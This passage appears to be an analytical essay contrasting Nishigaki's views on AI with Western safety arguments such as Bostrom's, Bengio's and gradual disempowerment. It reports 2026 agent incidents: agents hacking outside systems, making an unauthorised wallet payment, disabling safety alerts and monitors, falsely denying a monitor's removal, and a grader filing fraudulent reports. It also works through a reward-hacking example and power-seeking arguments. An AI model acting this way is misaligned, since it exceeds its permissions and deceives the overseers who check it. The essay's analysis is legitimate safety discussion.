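His objection to prompt training works better against courses in phrasing requests than against lessons that teach pupils to question the answers. Looking for mistakes in a chatbot's essay, for example, would exercise the judgement he wants pupils to have. He considers it essential for pupils to understand that the machine is calculating with bits.

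The interview then connects schoolwork with politics through the example of the wet ground, where people with different experience guess at different causes. The example is a better argument for variety among people than for a limit on machines. Nishigaki says that since nobody knows the future, people need time to gain experience and think, and then to look for common ground with those who disagree. They then choose the best answer available at the time from their different hypotheses. He sees this process as democracy, and education as raising people who can do it.

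If he is right, pupils who always asked the same chatbot before guessing would have less to contribute to a disagreement, even if the chatbot were correct, because they would all start from the same list of causes in the same order. On the other hand, the chatbot might suggest a cause that none of them had come across. A teacher could keep both benefits by having the pupils write down their own guesses before asking it.

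### The intelligence amplifier and its limit

*AI Jinruigaku* appeared in the same month as the interview. Kodansha presents the spread of conversational AI as already irreversible and recommends the book to everyone who can no longer live without AI, so the book's "third way" is unlikely to mean abstaining. The meaning of "super-ethics" in the subtitle is less clear, but it may extend an idea that Sakurai describes in an earlier paper, *AIと倫理* ("AI and Ethics"). Discussing the 2019 book by Nishigaki and Kawashima, Sakurai explains that Nishigaki uses "AI ethics" to mean social norms that people create out of shared feeling, rather than rules for an AI to obey.

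*AI Genron* proposes the intelligence amplifier as a remedy, which should increase people's power to live. The rule from the interview can be used to test whether a tool is an intelligence amplifier. For example, a spelling checker amplifies a writer's judgement if the writer can recognise the right word, but replaces it if the writer accepts every correction.

The lawyer in METI's example had the training to discover that the precedents were fictitious, but didn't check them because the conclusion was agreeable. Being able to judge is therefore not enough. Nishigaki's rule should also require users to do the checking, which is hardest to keep up when the machine is usually right.

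A different problem arises when users can't check the output. Most savers can't evaluate a recommendation to buy a particular share, and even a year later they won't know whether it was good advice or luck. A strict reading of the rule would forbid them to use AI for this, and as AI improves, it would forbid more of the uses people could gain most from. But savers can't check a human adviser's recommendation either. They rely on advisers partly because an adviser can explain the recommendation and be liable for it, so the rule might allow AI advice that a competent person has examined and takes responsibility for.

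METI's guidance suggests another way to extend the rule. It covers uses, such as the automatic screening of transactions, where the risks are not obvious from the output. In these cases the user's duty may include gathering information and taking precautions beforehand. Where AI makes the whole decision in a person's place, a company can compare the system's work with a reasonable person's and test it under real conditions, so that the user judges the system's record instead of each result.

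This is a sensible extension, but it moves the problem of trust to whoever compiles the record. METI lists the developer's own benchmark results among the evidence a company may consider. If customers have only those results, they are again trusting the people who run the machine, which is the situation Nishigaki compares to an oracle. Independent testers would help if they knew the work well enough to recognise a bad result.

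METI expects that once highly accurate systems are common, courts may compare a new system with them rather than with a human worker. A company could then find it harder to justify keeping a person in charge. If many companies replaced people for this reason, the result could be what some writers on AI risk call gradual disempowerment. Nishigaki's strictness about schools is useful here because somebody will still have to learn each kind of work well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

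## AI agents that misbehave: his view against Western AI safety arguments

Nishigaki worries about people handing their judgement to machines, while many AI safety researchers worry that people won't be able to control the machines. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases that bear on both worries. They involve agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, often with internet access, without a person approving each step. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

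### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI set up its disclosure page after an incident in July, when a group of its agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI called this the first known autonomous cyberattack by AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

In June another agent had entered a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during a test that involved researching spending on medicines. According to Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026), it reached aggregate statistics and file names, but OpenAI had no indication that it reached anyone's personal details. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects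 were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The four cases in Forlini's article also date from June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Its written reasoning raised the question of whether it had permission, then described the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out about three of the four cases only in August or September.

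Two later cases concerned the safety monitoring itself. On 3 October an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. Another agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed the program's monitor to make it match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI has also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

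### The safety researchers' reading

To a safety researcher, this kind of misbehavior requires an agent capable enough to find unwanted ways of reaching a goal, and a goal that leaves out something people care about. The agent doesn't have to be alive, conscious or able to make its own rules.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found deep learning, thinks that training may have taught the agents to cheat. Forlini quotes his essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September, which explains that if a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the agent anyway and makes similar cheating more likely.

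An invented example shows how good the scoring has to be. Suppose an agent earns 1 point when an automated grader accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. Honest work succeeds 30% of the time. Cheating always produces an answer that looks right, so it earns the point unless the grader catches it, which happens a fraction d of the time. Cheating then earns 1 − d points on average, against 0.3 for honest work, so training will favour cheating unless the grader catches more than 70% of it. If the engineers also deduct a point for each cheat caught, the average for cheating falls to 1 − 2d, and the grader has to catch only a little over 35%. But on tasks so hard that honest work almost never succeeds, the threshold rises to nearly 100% without the deduction and nearly 50% with it.

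The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which rests on two theses:

- **Orthogonality:** more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could devote itself to making paperclips.
- **Instrumental convergence:** some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals. They include staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. A machine that wants paperclips will make none after someone switches it off.

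Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved a version of the second thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which leaves three others open. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the four highest, the chance that its favourite outcome requires carrying on is 3/4. If carrying on leaves 99 outcomes open, the chance is 99/100. But engineers don't pick goals at random, and real agents don't choose perfectly, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a particular system is to resist shutdown.

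Nishigaki could easily accept the orthogonality thesis, since it doesn't attribute any higher wisdom to intelligent machines. But his case against absolute knowledge doesn't address Bostrom's argument, which requires only a machine that is very good at getting results.

The 2026 cases support the two theses unevenly. The wallet payment fits instrumental convergence fairly well, because the agent took money to finish an unrelated task. The October cases look more like instructions applied far too broadly, and OpenAI's account doesn't show that either agent was trying to protect itself. The false denial is harder to explain this way, although language models often misdescribe their own actions without any apparent plan. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, which should give better evidence than a few incidents.

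Bengio already considers the pattern alarming. In September he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those for nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A week later he told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. In October he addressed the companies' researchers in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

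Incidents with current agents are only indirect evidence about the more powerful systems that the companies are racing to build. Grace Huckins, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, considers human extinction by AI unlikely, but notes that the people who predicted it have been uncomfortably accurate about AI's capabilities and about how hard it is to make it behave as we want. Their accuracy is a reason to take their other predictions seriously, though forecasters who are right about the early steps can still be wrong about the outcome.

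### Why outside rules do not guarantee control

Nishigaki's distinction between autonomous and heteronomous systems concerns where a system's rules come from. People's ability to control a system depends on whether they can foresee what it will do, or notice and stop it in time. A machine whose rules come from outside, and which is therefore not autonomous in his sense, can still escape human control.

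In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It followed rules Morris had written and learned nothing, so it was about as heteronomous as a program can be. It still spread out of his control and disrupted thousands of machines.

Nishigaki's best argument for calling a learning machine heteronomous is that an outsider with its formulas, starting weights and inputs could recompute everything it did. Recomputing its actions would help an investigator, but it wouldn't have protected the Medicare website in June if nobody examined the agent's behaviour until later. To do the calculation in advance, the engineers would need to know all the inputs, including whatever the agent would find on the internet.

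The British computer scientist Mark Bishop shares much of Nishigaki's scepticism but still fears autonomous machines. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he argues that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight. Like Nishigaki, he discusses the Google network that learned to respond to cats. He applies John Searle's "Chinese room" argument to it, in which a person who follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters could give perfect replies without understanding any of them. Bishop concludes that a human mind working with a machine will always be more powerful than the machine alone, which is close to Nishigaki's case for the intelligence amplifier.

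But Bishop thinks the physicist Stephen Hawking was right that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He worries about "artificial stupidity", especially in weapons that attack without a human deciding to. He cites the example of a mother who runs after her children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier might recognise her fear, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. He also imagines robot armies facing each other across the Korean border, where a minor incursion could escalate to nuclear war.

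Bishop's less frightening example of escalation is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon, which in 2011 raised the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The biologist Michael Eisen, who wrote about it at the time, worked out that one program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's and the other at about 0.998 times. Each full round multiplied the price by roughly 1.27, and 52 rounds would take a $100 book past $20 million. Each rule was harmless enough alone, and the price could rise this way without either program understanding anything about books or money.

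Bishop is less persuasive when he asks why a robot that can't form its own goals would try to subjugate humanity unless an engineer had programmed it to. Bostrom answers that the robot might seek power as a step towards a different goal that an engineer gave it.

Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University in Tokyo, expects future systems to have this structure. In his *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social Change Brought About by the Coexistence of Humans and AI"), people give an autonomous AI a broad goal, such as keeping the house clean, and the AI works out its own sub-goals. He warns that if an AI began to rewrite its goals, people might lose control of it completely. The Japanese debate therefore includes the fear that Nishigaki plays down. Similarly, Bishop's chapter shows that a British sceptic about machine minds can still expect catastrophe.

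### The people behind the agents

Nishigaki's theory supports a reading of the incidents that holds people responsible, though this is an inference from his general position and not something he said about OpenAI. On this reading, the agents can't be responsible for anything because they had no alternatives in his sense. People at OpenAI chose the agents' tasks, set up the scoring, allowed internet access and decided how closely to watch them.

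OpenAI's fixes fit this reading, since people could have decided on each of them before June. Forlini reports that the company strengthened its security and grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended monitoring to all of that activity.

Nishigaki might also object to OpenAI's statement that a model "questioned whether it had permission", because this wording makes the agent sound like what he calls a quasi-subject. He would regard the agent's written reasoning as symbols with no bodily need or experience behind them. A safety researcher can agree and still find the symbols useful. If text about permission often comes before an unauthorised act, engineers can monitor for it.

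Gebru and Bender make the accusation directly in the September article that also criticised the mathematical announcements. They argue that the hacking incidents were security failures, and that talk of "rogue models" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They think AI companies use humanlike language to make their software seem like an early form of general intelligence. Bender (2026) goes further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. Nishigaki wouldn't need to go that far, since he wants people to use AI and mainly objects to how they understand it.

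They are right that a company shouldn't be able to blame its product, but weak security and a dangerous tendency in the model can both be present. If an autopilot fails and a plane crashes, the airline and the manufacturer have to answer for it, and engineers still need to find out what the autopilot did. Safety researchers don't generally excuse the companies either. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and also warns that future systems may have drives that differ from those of their overseers.

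Australia's response treats the agent as dangerous but holds the company responsible. The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching safety rules, refusing independent checks or reporting incidents late. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a company develops a model that does harm and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to stop it, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether the model had a will of its own.

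The proposal also responds to a gap of the kind Nishigaki feared. Information Age reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. OpenAI may not be the only party at fault, since Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the breach also exposed gaps in Australia's own defences.

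The grading fits Nishigaki's argument better than anything else in the record. OpenAI used AI models to grade other AI models' work. In the hospital data case, the grader accepted some of the agent's answers, rejected others and didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access. In a separate case on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. If engineers relied on such graders without checking them, that was close to what Nishigaki means by abdication, and on Bengio's account it may also have trained the agents to cheat. However, human graders would be far slower and might miss many of the same cheats.

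### Losing control by handing it over

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that combines the two worries. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system tried to take control. Economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, the people who run those institutions have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

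Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, since a company that keeps slower human staff may lose business to one that doesn't. The changes can also reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers could use its profits to lobby against laws that protect them, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies would have less to fear from voters who objected.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023), a Japanese paper, had described a similar situation several years earlier. In its "ecosystem scenario", many AI agents depend on one another, and society depends on them so heavily that nobody can shut them down, as with the internet or the power grid today. This could happen even if all the agents were below human level. The scenario is much like Nishigaki's cloud AI network. He asks whether that network could ever reach absolute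 knowledge, but whether anyone could still turn it off matters at least as much.

Kurihara finds the idea of handing judgement to AI attractive. He doubts that people can solve problems such as war and global warming by themselves, and expects them to entrust hard decisions to AI after enough good experiences with easier ones. He calls this a choice based on trust, not rule by AI. In his ideal, AI watches over humanity like a Buddha who never reveals himself, and steers people without their noticing.

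It is hard to see how people could withdraw their trust from something whose interventions they don't notice. In Nishigaki's account, the public at least knows it is listening to an oracle. Yet Kurihara shares some of Nishigaki's worries about dependence. Kurihara (2026) warns in *AI Ethics* that relying too much on AI weakens people's own thinking, and his earlier paper suggests that too much screen-based teaching in primary school may do more harm than good.

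Nishigaki and Kulveit's group differ most over the remedy. Nishigaki asks people to keep the initiative and use AI where they can judge the result. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, many who follow this advice will lose out to competitors who don't, so governments would have to change the incentives as well. Nishigaki also expects a few people to rule through AI, but they would face the same pressure to defer to their machines and might not keep control for long.

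The table compares the three positions. Nishigaki's column applies his general view to the 2026 agents, and the last row gives tests that follow from each position.

| | Nishigaki | Bostrom and Bengio | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of danger** | People who trust machines too much or use them to rule others | Capable systems with badly specified goals | Institutions that stop needing people |
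| **Who is responsible** | Those who build, run and rely on the machines | Mainly the companies, for Bengio | Many actors, each responding to competition |
| **What to do first** | Keep human judgement in charge and teach people how machines work | Limit dangerous development until developers can show that it is safe | Track and protect human influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| **Evidence against it** | Agents that keep escaping control despite careful design and close human supervision | Much more capable agents that reliably stay within their limits, even when they could evade detection | People who keep real power after AI does most of the work |
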